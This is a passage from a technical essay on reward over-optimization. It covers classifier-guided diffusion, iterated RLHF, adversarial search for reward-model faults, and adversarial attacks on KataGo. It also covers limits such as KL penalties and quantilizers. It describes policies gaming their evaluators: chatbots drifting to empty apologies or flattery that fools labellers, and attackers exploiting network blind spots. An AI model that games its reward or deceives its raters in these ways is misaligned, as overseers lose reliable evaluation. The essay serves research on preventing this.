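FID is also a weak measure here because it depends on a classifier, Inception. Ho and Salimans warned in 2021 that repeated steps along a classifier's gradient resemble an adversarial attack on Inception, which could improve FID without improving the images. Studies of chatbots have the same problem when the gold model shares the evaluator's errors.

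For that reason the survey of human raters is better evidence. Kawar and colleagues picked 200 classes and made one image of each with each classifier, starting from the same random seed. Raters saw each pair in random order with the class name and chose which image was more realistic and better matched the description. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier's image, 32.4% favoured the ordinary one's, and the rest were "same". More raters preferred the robust image in 123 pairs and the ordinary image in 63, with 14 ties. At least on these measures, people noticed a difference between the two classifiers' images, though their FID scores differed by only 0.12. Raters clearly preferred the ordinary classifier's image in a handful of pairs, mostly because of better lighting, colour saturation and focus.

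### How far the scale can go

Each classifier in that comparison ran at its own best guidance scale, which was 0.5 for the ordinary one and 1 for the robust one. Making the classifier robust therefore allowed twice the guidance scale before FID got worse. Kawar and colleagues chose these scales from 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, and measured precision and recall up to a scale of 4.

| Guidance scale | Precision, ordinary | Precision, robust | Recall, ordinary | Recall, robust |
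|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

At any given scale, the robust classifier did at least as well on both measures. Its recall was lower in the main comparison, 0.56 against 0.59, because it was run at twice the scale.

Images guided by either classifier became less varied as the guidance scale rose. At scale 4 the images had the highest precision, a measure of realism, but they covered only about 0.4 of the range of real images, down from 0.65. Making the classifier robust barely slowed this loss, because no classifier that scores one image at a time can measure variety.

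Results on the small CIFAR-10 photographs are less favourable. FID was 7.67 without guidance. Both classifiers did best at scale 0.125, where the ordinary one reached 7.62 and the robust one 7.58. By scale 0.5 the figures were 7.87 and 7.79, both worse than with no guidance. This is the familiar pattern in which true reward rises and then falls as optimization pressure grows, and robustness did not double the best scale as it had on ImageNet. A larger hardening radius made no clear difference either. At scale 0.25, classifiers hardened at radius 0.25, 0.5 and 1 reached 7.62, 7.60 and 7.63.

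Kawar and colleagues also tested their classifier without the generator. Starting from photographs, they took seven gradient steps towards a chosen class, with a total movement of up to 100, or 200 times the training radius. The robust classifier's images showed recognisable features of the chosen class and less of the speckled noise that the ordinary classifier produced. The gradients stayed meaningful well outside the region where training had enforced robustness, although the distance bound allows very large errors there. But the evidence is a set of example pictures, and seven steps from a real photograph is much weaker optimization than the thousands of updates that reinforcement learning can apply to a policy.

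### Guidance as optimization with a KL penalty

At scale s, guidance aims for a distribution proportional to

π₀(x) · p(y | x)^s,

where π₀ is the generator's own distribution. Write the score as log p(y | x) and set β = 1/s, and this becomes π₀(x) · exp(score/β), the exact solution of optimization with a KL penalty. The generator is the base policy, the classifier is the evaluator, and turning up the guidance scale lowers the price of a nat. The best scales on ImageNet, 0.5 and 1, correspond to β = 2 and β = 1. Guidance never tests an evaluator against an optimizer without limits, because the limit is part of the method.

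The KL formula describes the sampler exactly only at s = 1 and is an approximation at other scales. Kawar and colleagues report that Chao and colleagues (2021) proved that other scales don't generally correspond to a valid probability distribution. This happens because guidance applies the classifier to half-finished images. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to end up as a perfect hen, with p = 1, or as something else, with p = 0. The right probability for the noisy image is 0.5. At s = 2, the exact method would weight it by the average of p² over the two endings, which is 0.5, but guidance weights it by 0.5², which is 0.25.

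The formula still shows why guidance avoids catastrophic Goodhart. A probability can't exceed 1, so its logarithm can't exceed 0, and the score has no upper tail. The score can be extremely low, but an optimizer gains nothing from low scores.

The cap also limits how much guidance can raise the probability of any single image. Guidance multiplies an image's probability by p^s/Z, where Z is the generator's average of p^s. Since p^s is at most 1, no image becomes more than 1/Z times as likely. Suppose the generator already draws hens, and the classifier gives its images an average probability of 0.5. At scale 1, Z is 0.5, so no image can become more than twice as likely. At scale 4, Z is at least 0.5⁴, so no image can become more than 16 times as likely. A fooling pattern that the generator would produce once in a billion images would then appear at most 16 times in a billion. In the heavy-tailed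 example, equally rare answers became ten million times as likely.

The generator rarely produces adversarial patterns, and a capped classifier score can't make up for that. This doesn't require a robust classifier, which fits the finding that an ordinary one delivered most of the improvement. Making the classifier robust improves the choice among the images the generator does produce.

An ordinary reward model has no such cap, so this argument would apply to reward-model guidance only if a cap were added.

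### Synthesis without a generator

If the generator is mainly responsible for the quality of guided images, removing it should expose the evaluator's weaknesses. Adversarially robust classifiers do surprisingly well without a generator. Santurkar and colleagues (2019) used a single robust classifier to synthesize images, fill in missing parts of pictures and increase their resolution. Kawar and colleagues describe the results as basic, and the later work they cite used robust classifiers to improve images that a generator had already made.

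Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, went further and used models that nobody had hardened. These were CLIP models, which turn images and texts into lists of 512 numbers so that a picture and its description get similar lists. The evaluator's score is the similarity between the image's list and the description's. An image has about 300 times as many values as its list, so a vast number of images share nearly the same list, and most of them look like noise. An optimizer that changes the pixels directly almost always ends on one of these noisy images, with a nearly perfect score. Small changes to an image can also fool CLIP models, so they lack even local robustness.

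Fort and Whitaker kept the images natural by changing how the optimizer updates them. They wrote the image as a sum of layers at every resolution from 1×1 to 224×224, each stretched to full size, and adjusted all the layers at once. The 1×1 layer has one value per colour, which changes all 50,176 pixels together, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients over those pixels. An adversarial speckle that alternates from pixel to pixel mostly cancels in that sum, while a broad change such as a darker sky adds up. The optimizer therefore builds large shapes quickly and fine detail slowly. This is a likely reason the method works, although Fort and Whitaker say they lack a complete theory.

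The optimizer also increased the average score of 32 copies of the image at a time, each randomly shifted by up to 56 pixels and with random noise added. A pattern that scores well only when every pixel is exactly right loses its score under these changes, much as it would under randomized smoothing. Fort and Whitaker ran the search for only 100 steps.

The finished pictures are recognisable scenes, such as a volcano erupting in Iceland or Cambridge on a winter night. In photographs, the strength of a pattern falls with the square of its fineness, and the generated images follow nearly the same curve. When Fort and Whitaker optimized the pixels directly, they got adversarial patterns. Adding the random shifts, the noise and an ensemble of three CLIP models produced some structure, but coherent scenes appeared only when they also added the layers. A single CLIP model was enough for good results,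 though some CLIP models made very poor generators for no obvious reason.

The layers make bad images harder to reach in 100 steps but don't remove them, since the 224×224 layer alone can still produce any image. The method therefore partly hardens the evaluator, through the random copies, and partly restricts the optimizer, through the layers and the short search. Fort and Whitaker present example images rather than a quality score and report that quality varies across runs and prompts.

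One exploit remained despite all of these measures. The optimizer sometimes wrote the description into the picture as text, because an image containing the words for a scene also matches its description. Fort and Whitaker suppressed this by subtracting a fraction of the image's similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". They used a similar correction to stop the optimizer from stacking several pictures on top of one another. Written words are natural image content, so neither a preference for natural images nor local hardening would rule them out.

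### The dispute over generated faces

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) uses face generators as evidence about learning human values. Writers on AI risk had argued that values are fragile, because a world optimized for everything people care about except, say, avoiding boredom might be terrible. Grace replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose doesn't look human, yet systems that learn faces from data almost never leave out the nose. If small errors in a learned model of faces still give good faces, small errors in a learned model of values might still give a good world.

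Critics replied in online discussions that a face generator has a much easier task than an evaluator. The website Grace used draws typical faces from a learned distribution. People don't search for the image that a fixed classifier rates most face-like, because they expect the result to be grotesque. An AI system that used a learned evaluator to choose plans would search for the highest-scoring plan, so the evaluator would have to stay accurate under a kind of search that the face generator never undergoes.

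A defender of the comparison replied that diffusion models don't work by maximizing a classifier's score, and that planners needn't either. Giving the generator more computing power makes images more realistic, and giving the classifier more makes them match the request better. Grotesque images appear only if a developer turns the guidance scale up so far that the generator has little influence. A planner could combine a generator of realistic plans with an evaluator in the same way, and developers could scale the two together.

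The critics accepted that a generator keeps images realistic, but they said it does so by trading quality for typicality. This does little harm for faces, which are common in the training images. One critic made the testable prediction that if researchers trained a generator on every kind of image except faces, then used a classifier to guide it towards faces, good faces would be very hard or impossible to get.

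The reweighting formula supports this prediction. Suppose the classifier gives ordinary scenes a face probability of one in a million, but one in a million of the generator's images is an odd pattern that the classifier rates at 0.9.

| | Odd patterns at scale 1 | Odd patterns at scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator that never draws faces | 47% | almost 100% |
| Generator that draws faces 1% of the time | 0.01% | 0.01% |

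In the second row, real faces also score 0.9, and they outnumber the odd patterns by 10,000 to 1 at any scale. In the first row, no images that score as high outnumber the patterns. Hardening the evaluator would help if it lowered the patterns' score to that of the ordinary scenes, but the first generator would then still draw ordinary scenes, because it produces no faces for any evaluator to select.

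The critics had a similar worry about planning. They argued that most good futures would look strange today, so a penalty on strangeness would exclude many of the best plans along with the worst. The defender replied that a planner could train on simulations from its own model of the world and so learn to propose things no person has tried. This would let the generator produce strange but good plans, though the evaluator would then have to judge plans unlike its training examples. To address this, the defender proposed to keep retraining the evaluator alongside the generator.

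*Direct Ascent Synthesis* produced recognisable scenes with three CLIP models and a careful search, without any generator. This weakens the assumption, shared by both sides, that a classifier alone can't produce realistic images. The defender had argued that a classifier learns only the boundaries between categories, not which images are realistic. The paper's result is less reassuring about unlimited search, because the scenes depended on how carefully the search was done.

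The defender also argued that judging plans may be much easier than making them, since classifiers outperformed people at recognising images years before generators could draw realistic ones. A critic replied that even a large number of perfect human labellers would not be enough, because a system under heavy optimization pressure could learn to produce outcomes that only look good. The defender didn't dispute that a weak evaluator is dangerous, and said the planner's worst failure would be a strong generator paired with an evaluator that can't tell good plans from bad ones. The equivalent in image generation would be a flawless picture of a corpse when the user had asked for a happy person.

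Anyone can spot that mistake by looking at the picture, and the raters in the 2022 survey needed only a glance at each pair. Overseers can't judge a plan at a glance before they carry it out, so they depend much more heavily on the evaluator.

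## Retraining the evaluator on the faults the optimizer finds

In every experiment so far where optimization ruined the true reward, the evaluator stayed the same while the optimizer improved. Defenders of learned evaluators reply that this is the wrong test, because developers can retrain the evaluator on the faults the optimizer finds.

1. Optimize the policy against the current evaluator.
2. Collect the outputs that score highest.
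3. Have a labeller compare them with ordinary outputs.
4. Add these comparisons to the earlier ones and retrain the evaluator on all of them.
5. Go back to step 1, and stop when the high-scoring outputs are also good.

Suppose that, before optimization, one in 10,000 of the apologising chatbot's answers is empty flattery, which is as worthless as the apologies and also scores +1. At β = 0.1, about 99% of the optimized answers in the first round are apologies and 1% are flattery. Labellers mark the apologies down, and the retrained evaluator gives them −1. In the second round the apologies vanish, but flattery rises to 69% of answers. Another round of labels removes that too. A third fault, with the same score but a base rate of one in a million, would reach only 2% of answers at this β, so the developer might reasonably stop. Halving β to 0.05 would raise that fault to 99.8% of answers, and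 the developer would have to start retraining again.

Step 2 also helps against the rare, extreme cheating that heavy-tailed errors allow, because sorting all the answers by score puts the cheating answers at the top.

### The discriminator as a moving evaluator

Image researchers have run a version of this loop since 2014, when Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN pairs a generator, which makes images, with a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell those images from real photographs. The generator follows the discriminator's gradient towards images that look more real, and the discriminator trains on the new images. Nobody has to label the images by hand, because the developer knows which ones came from the generator.

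If the discriminator sees equal numbers of real and generated images, its best estimate that an image is real is

p_real / (p_real + p_gen),

where the two terms are how often that image occurs among real and generated images. Suppose an odd texture appears in one real photograph in 100,000 but in one generated image in 1,000. The discriminator should give it about a 1% chance of being real. As the generator stops producing the texture, the estimate climbs back to 50%.

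The formula implies that a moving evaluator can penalise a lack of variety, which a fixed evaluator that scores one image at a time can't do. If the generator draws snowy hens four times as often as they occur in photographs, every snowy hen scores 20%, however realistic it is. But when the loop succeeds, the discriminator gives everything 50%, including the faults it used to catch, so the developer ends up with a good generator and an evaluator that would be useless against another optimizer.

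In *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a discriminator to two already trained diffusion models, DeCo and PixelGen, whose images lacked fine detail. They kept each model's original training objective and gave the discriminator's score a weight of 0.1. The discriminator judged only images from the less noisy steps, where the layout had already settled. For comparison, they trained copies of both models for just as long without a discriminator. In the table, the prompt score measures how well an image matches its description.

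| | DeCo, no discriminator | DeCo, discriminator | PixelGen, no discriminator | PixelGen, discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 33.27 | 28.59 | 33.94 | 33.20 |
| Recall | 0.361 | 0.406 | 0.319 | 0.403 |
| Prompt score | 81.6 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 80.8 |

Recall rose, whereas guidance by a fixed classifier had lowered it. Lin and colleagues note that adversarial training usually lowers recall too, so the original objective may be much of the reason the images stayed varied.

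Training was sensitive to the balance between the two networks. The discriminator's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 20 times the generator's. When the researchers raised the generator's rate tenfold, training collapsed, even though the discriminator's rate was still twice as high. Raising the weight on the discriminator's score from 0.01 to 1 improved the ratings from models that judge the quality of single images, but worsened two measures of how closely the images as a group resemble real ones. One of those quality models rated real photographs 0.57 and the DeCo images 0.77, so a higher rating from it doesn't mean a more realistic picture.

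The same procedure gave no comparable gains for two latent diffusion models, which generate a compressed code that a frozen decoder turns into pixels. In one variant, recall fell from 0.433 to 0.188. In one of the models, the decoder weakened changes in fine detail by a factor of 3.5 to 11 compared with changing the pixels directly. A discriminator may therefore detect a fault that the generator has no practical way to correct.

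### Repeated rounds of human feedback

For chatbots the loop needs labels, because no dataset contains a perfect answer to every question. Companies already collect new comparisons and retrain their reward models periodically. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tests whether this ends over-optimization or only delays it. The experiment ran four rounds of the loop, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters as the labeller, a policy of 410 million and evaluators of 70 or 160 million. Each round produced new comparisons on 1,000 prompts, followed by 6,000 steps of PPO. The KL penalty was only 0.0001 per nat, and some policies moved more than 200 nats from the base policy.

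In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at very high divergence. The gap between the evaluator's score and the gold reward narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third.

Retraining on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Some of that advantage comes from the amount of data, since Gao and colleagues found that more data reduces over-optimization. But an evaluator trained only on the latest round's comparisons, with no more data than the first evaluator had, also avoided the collapse. This suggests that comparisons of the current policy's answers are more useful for training than comparisons of the base policy's answers. Retraining on all the data takes more compute each round. Over four rounds, it takes 1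 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units of evaluator training, compared with 4 units if each round uses only its own data.

Restarting the policy from the base model each round was also the safest choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead, it over-optimized again in the second round, and the average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. The policy's answers had become so uniform that a better evaluator had few distinct answers to reward. Restarting avoids this but limits how far the policy can improve.

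Some over-optimization remained after four rounds under every design. In all four rounds, the distributions of the evaluator's scores and the gold rewards also diverged increasingly as the policy moved far from the base. The loop had improved the evaluator in the region where it had collected data, but the errors returned beyond that region.

### Searching for faults before training

Waiting for the policy to find a fault wastes a training run. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate language model to find faults in advance. Its reward was the target evaluator's score minus a multiple of a second evaluator's score, as long as the target's score was above its average for the base policy's answers. An answer that one evaluator scores high and the other scores very low is probably bad.

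The attacks targeted three leading evaluators, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Four people, who didn't know which method had produced each answer, judged 50 pairs per method. An attack succeeded if the evaluator preferred the answer that the human judge thought worse.

| Evaluator attacked | People | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion | 100% | 99% | 99% | repeating the prompt |
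| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | no punctuation |

People judged that an older attack, which swaps words for synonyms, succeeded in only 13% to 20% of pairs. The faults found in one evaluator mostly didn't transfer to others, so each evaluator needs its own search.

To repair an evaluator, Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 adversarial answers with ordinary ones, labeled the ordinary ones as better without asking anyone, and trained a new evaluator from scratch on the enlarged dataset. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired evaluators kept improving for two to three times as many steps before over-optimization set in. Peak quality rose only slightly, so the gain was mostly in stability. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial examples made the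 final policy worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike. The process took 672 GPU hours, three times the 224 that ordinary training needed.

This is the most encouraging result for the loop, but the final test used the same search that had supplied the training examples. An evaluator can pass that test and still have faults that a different search would find. The method also can't find a fault that both evaluators share, because it searches for disagreement between them.

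Disagreement is informative only when it is large. In a test with a gold model, it correlated strongly with the quality of adversarial answers (−0.70) but hardly at all with that of ordinary answers (−0.05). Penalizing disagreement during normal policy training, as some developers do, may therefore mostly add noise.

### Lowering scores without new labels

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, shortened the loop further by training the evaluator directly against best-of-n. Their method adjusts the evaluator to minimise

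(average score of best-of-n answers − average score of reference answers) + w · (loss on human comparisons),

where the reference answers usually come from a policy that imitates the dataset, and w is a fixed weight. At each step, the current evaluator picks its favourite of n answers from the base policy. The update then lowers the score of that favourite relative to the reference, unless doing so would make the evaluator predict the human choices much less well. No separate adversary has to be trained, because an evaluator's own favourites already have the highest scores that any best-of-n selection could get from it.

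In the chatbot example, if labellers have never compared an apology with an ordinary answer, the human data give no reason to keep the apology's score high. The pessimistic term lowers it until apologies no longer score highest. But an excellent, unusual answer that no labeller has seen loses points in the same way. The method's guarantee therefore doesn't cover improvements outside the data. Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-n with their evaluator does about as well as best-of-n with any other evaluator, as long as the dataset covers the answers the other evaluator would select.

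On a standard summarization dataset, the share of comparisons in which best-of-n beat a human-written summary rose from 32.0% to 39.2%. The researchers also trained a policy with PPO and no KL penalty. The policy moved far from the dataset's distribution and still performed about as well as the leading methods or better. So a KL penalty isn't always necessary when the evaluator is pessimistic, at least on summaries, which are short and closely tied to a source text. But the training opponent chooses from only n answers at a time. With n = 100, a fault that the base policy produces once in a million answers would appear in about one in 10,000 sets of answers, so training would rarely lower the evaluator's score for it.

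### Go, where the rules give the true reward

The chatbot studies all use a model or a small group of people as a stand-in for the true reward. The board game Go avoids this problem because its rules decide who won. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search that looks ahead. The search's strength depends on its number of visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move, and 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

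In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and others trained an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, though amateurs could beat the adversary. The adversary tricked KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones that the network wrongly judged safe, then captured the ring. People can learn this cyclic attack and can easily learn to defend against it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developer had already added hand-made cyclic positions to a small fraction of the program's training games, initially 0.08%. The researchers ran nine rounds in which KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the architecture.

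They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The last column gives the attacker's training compute as a share of the defender's, which includes the defender's original training.

| Defended program | New attacker | Attacker's wins | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with added positions, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| KataGo with more added positions, May 2024 | cyclic attack | 56% at 65,536 visits | not given here |
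| KataGo after nine rounds | ninth-round attacker | 42% at 65,536 visits | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | newly trained attacker | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 | under 5% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic attack | 78% at 65,536 visits | not given here |

The defences worked against the attacks KataGo had trained on. After each round, it usually won over 95% of its games against the adversary it had just faced, and it kept beating the earlier ones. The defences also made new attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, the research institute FAR.AI's account of the study, reports that another cyclic attacker beat the December 2023 program in 65% of games at 4,096 visits but in only 27% at 65,536. The newly trained attacker in the table almost stopped winning once KataGo searched more deeply. But no defended program withstood every new attacker, and most of the successful attacks were variations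 on the same ring.

Go is in some ways an easy test, because the loop had exact labels, a superhuman defender and a narrow set of legal moves. Even so, one well-understood weakness remained after nine rounds. In one respect, though, the test is harsher than ordinary chatbot training. A Go attacker trains on the real result of the game, so it searches directly for the network's errors, while a chatbot policy trains only on the evaluator's score and finds errors as a by-product.

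Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still protect a Go program completely, because defending against any fixed attack took little compute. In their training loop, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them, so faster attack methods would allow many more rounds. They also suggest training against a population of strategies, or updating the defender while an attacker is still learning.

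### How many faults there are

Whether the loop can end depends on how much each round repairs. Suppose that labelling one fault fixes the evaluator only within distance r of it, and that the optimizer can reach anything within distance R. The volume of a ball in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of its radius, so covering the large ball with small ones takes at least

(R/r)^d

of them. If R is twice r, covering the large ball takes at least 4 small ones in two dimensions, 1,024 in ten and about 10^30 in a hundred. At a billion labels per second, the last of these would take about 40 trillion years. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, doubling the radius takes at least 10^45,313 balls.

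The argument assumes that a repair never helps beyond its own ball. Real networks generalize, so marking down ten empty apologies will usually lower the score of one worded differently. But in Go, a network can generalize much less than people do. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained that the number of kinds of cyclic position is combinatorially large. The ring can be big or small, solid or loosely connected, with or without an enclosed space of its own. The group inside can be alive, dead or undecided, and there can be a ring within the ring. If ten such features had only two values each, there would be 1,024 kinds. The developer expects each adversary to find one or two flaws, more or less arbitrarily, and exploit those without discovering the others. At that rate, repairing 1,024 separate flaws would take at least 512 rounds.

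The gift attack has a different cause. KataGo gives away two stones in a shape where doing so is usually harmless, but here a rule against repeating earlier positions makes it disastrous. According to the developer, the network's predictions for these positions don't change when the rule does. The rule matters so rarely that the network has almost no chance to learn to apply it from ordinary practice games.

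The best reply to the covering argument is that real optimizers visit very few of the outputs they could reach. Reinforcement learning produces text that was already fairly likely under the policy, and most of the 10^30 balls contain nothing a chatbot would ever write. If the outputs visited in training varied along only five dimensions, reaching ten times as far would take at least 100,000 balls rather than 10^100. The chatbot results fit this explanation, since the attack by Bukharin and colleagues stopped succeeding after two rounds.

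How well retraining works depends on who runs the optimizer. A company that trains its own chatbot needs an evaluator that is accurate on the outputs its own training run reaches. It can retrain the evaluator alongside the policy, inspect the result and stop. If it then freezes the evaluator and uses it, for example, to filter other people's outputs or choose among an agent's plans, later optimizers may reach outputs that the training run did not. KataGo was in this position, and new attackers kept finding rings that earlier ones had missed.

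Even with a single optimizer, the number of retraining rounds depends on the optimization pressure. At β = 0.1, a fault with a one-point lead comes to make up more than half of the chatbot's answers only if the base policy produces it more than about once in 22,000 answers. If at least half of the base policy's answers are ordinary, there can be at most about 22,000 such faults, however many dimensions text has. At β = 0.05, the limit is about 485 million. With no penalty, the formula gives no limit.

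### Whether the labeller can recognise a fault

The loop repairs only the faults that labellers can see. Suppose that labellers enjoy the chatbot's flattery and prefer it to an ordinary answer 88% of the time. An evaluator that fits their choices perfectly will give flattery a lead of 2 points, up from 1. At β = 0.1, flattery then makes up more than 99.99% of the answers instead of 69%, and further rounds of labelling confirm the mistake. Over many rounds, the loop removes the faults that labellers notice and dislike, so the optimizer comes to favour the outputs that fool them best.

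Using a stronger model as the labeller makes the loop cheaper but may not solve this. In the study by Bukharin and colleagues, people confirmed 83% of the attacks against the Llama-Nemotron evaluator, but the Llama judge confirmed only 24%. A developer who relied on that judge would have left most of those faults in place. The automatic labels can also be wrong. If the success rate during training were also about 83%, about one in six of the answers marked as worse would be as good as the ordinary answer or better, and retraining would teach the evaluator to mark down good answers.

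Wolf and colleagues avoid the problem because the gold model that labels the answers also defines the true reward. Their plateau after three rounds therefore shows what the loop achieves with a labeller that makes no mistakes.

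## Ways to limit the optimizer

Retraining repairs the evaluator and leaves the optimizer free to search. Developers can also restrict the search, so that the faults still in the evaluator do less damage. Most of these limits act on how many times likelier an output has become,

w(y) = π(y) / π₀(y).

A KL limit restricts the average of log w over the new policy's outputs. Other limits restrict the average of w itself or its largest value. The choice of limit matters most for a policy that usually behaves normally and occasionally cheats. In the power-law example, two such policies each raised the average score from 1.5 to 16.5.

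| | Cheats once in 100 answers | Cheats once in 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score when cheating | above 1,000 | above 1,000,000 |
| Increase in the probability of cheating | 10 million times | 10 trillion times |
| Average of log w (KL), in nats | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| Log of the average of w, in nats | 11.5 | 18.4 |
| Log of the largest w, in nats | 16.1 | 29.9 |

As the cheating becomes rarer and more extreme, its KL cost disappears while the other two costs rise.

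### KL penalties, KL budgets and early stopping

With a KL penalty of weight β, how far the policy moves depends on the scale of the scores relative to β. A KL budget avoids this problem because rescaling the scores doesn't change the best policy within the budget.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) first used a constant penalty per token for diverging from the base model. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough score, the penalty was too small to matter, but when they raised it enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything useful. They then built a network that can't exceed a set limit on total divergence, and raised that limit gradually during training to 10 or 20 nats.

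Neither a penalty nor a budget accounts for where the evaluator is reliable. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that this makes the right strength for the limit hard to find. If the limit is too weak, the policy reaches answers unlike any in the evaluator's training data. If it is too strong, the policy stays near its starting point, even though the evaluator may judge many answers farther from it quite well.

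Early stopping limits the number of training steps instead, and Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect. It is hard to know when to stop. By their formula for reinforcement learning, stopping at a quarter of the ideal divergence keeps 85% of the possible gain in gold reward, while stopping at four times the ideal keeps 61%, so it is safer to stop too soon than too late. Dai and colleagues describe a variant, Constrained PPO, which stops the policy from pushing a reward model's score past the point where the score is still useful, though someone still has to find that point.

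### Best-of-n and quantilizers

Best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely. With n = 100, an answer that the base policy writes once in a billion times appears at most once in ten million. Zhang and colleagues prove that the Rényi divergence of best-of-n from the base policy is at most log n at every order. The Rényi divergence is a family of measures that includes KL and gives more weight to large probability ratios as its order rises. For n = 100, the KL divergence is at most 3.6 nats, and the divergence at any order is at most 4.6 nats. Best-of-n therefore can't combine a low KL divergence with a huge increase in the probability of rare, extreme cheating.

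Best-of-n can still lower the true reward. In simulations by Kwa and colleagues with heavy-tailed errors, the decline usually began at 100 to 1,000 candidates. Best-of-n also takes a lot of compute, because every answer needs n drafts.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a related limit called a quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced it, gives the example of an agent told to win money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's outputs by score and draws at random from the top fraction q. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a closed form:

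π(y) = π₀(y)/q if the score is above the threshold, and 0 if it is below,

where outputs exactly at the threshold share the remaining probability in proportion to π₀. No output becomes more than 1/q times likelier. It follows that for any kind of harm, the quantilizer's average harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's. If the base policy would crash the market once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 1% would do so at most once in 10,000.

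This guarantee assumes nothing about the evaluator, which could be worse than random. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely safe, but optimizing as hard as possible might select the rotten one.

The cap still allows the apologising chatbot to apologise more often. Apologies make up 1% of its answers, and all of them rank in the top tenth. With q = 10%, the quantilizer draws from that tenth, so it apologises 10% of the time. With q = 1%, it always apologises.

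The cap applies to good outputs too. With q = 1%, a brilliant answer that the base policy writes once in a million times appears at most once in 10,000. Choosing q is also an open problem. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studied quantilizers in reinforcement learning with a threshold given in advance, and left open the question of when an agent could adjust the threshold itself. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trustworthy base distribution would come from.

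The cap is weaker when it is applied separately to each step of a plan. If an agent chooses each of ten steps with q = 10%, the whole plan can become ten billion times more likely. The 1/q limit holds for the whole plan only if the quantilizer ranks whole plans, which are much harder to sample and score.

### Reweighting under a Rényi limit

The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

D_α(π‖π₀) = 1/(α − 1) · log E_π[ w^(α−1) ],

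where E_π is the average over the new policy's outputs. As α approaches 1, it becomes the KL divergence. At order 2 it is the log of the average w, and it equals log(1 + χ²), where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the average w minus 1. As α grows without limit, it approaches the log of the largest w. For a given policy, the divergence never falls as the order rises.

Zhang and colleagues derive the policy with the highest average score under such a limit. They treat each answer separately. The optimizer chooses w to maximise

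(score − t) · w − λ · w^α,

where t is the price of keeping the probabilities equal to 1 in total, and λ is the price of staying within the limit. If the score is below t, the best choice is w = 0. Otherwise, setting the derivative to zero makes w^(α−1) proportional to score − t. Therefore

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · max(score(y) − t, 0)^(1/(α−1)).

A divergence penalty of order above 1 reweights each answer by a power of its score above t, whereas a KL penalty reweights exponentially. Suppose one answer scores 1 point above t and another scores 10 points above it. A KL penalty with β = 1 multiplies the higher-scoring answer's probability by about 8,100 times as much as the other's. At order 2 the ratio is 10, and at order 3 it is about 3.2. As the order rises further, the exponent goes to zero and every answer above t gets the same factor, as in a quantilizer.

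The truncation at t removes answers with low scores and keeps the highest ones, so the protection against extreme scores must come from the slower growth of w above t. Zhang and colleagues instead credit the truncation with limiting the influence of those scores.

A large enough limit on divergence offers no protection. If the top-scoring answers have total probability m under the base policy, a limit of log(1/m) nats lets the optimized policy give only those answers. The chatbot's base policy apologizes in 1% of its answers, so a limit of about 4.6 nats lets the optimized policy apologize every time, whatever the order of the divergence.

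### What the Rényi bound covers

Zhang and colleagues prove that if scores have tails like exp(−t^θ), any policy satisfies

E_π[score] − E_π₀[score] ≤ C · ( 2^(1/θ) · [D_α + c]^(1/θ) + 2 ),

where C measures the spread of the scores and c depends on α and θ. For heavy tails (θ below 1), a KL limit allows the score to rise without bound, while a Rényi limit does not.

For the tail exp(−√t) at order 2, the proof requires c to be about 9.1, so the bound allows a gain of about 335 × C even at zero divergence, when the policy hasn't changed. The theorem shows that the gain is finite, but its constants are too large for the bound to help a developer choose a limit.

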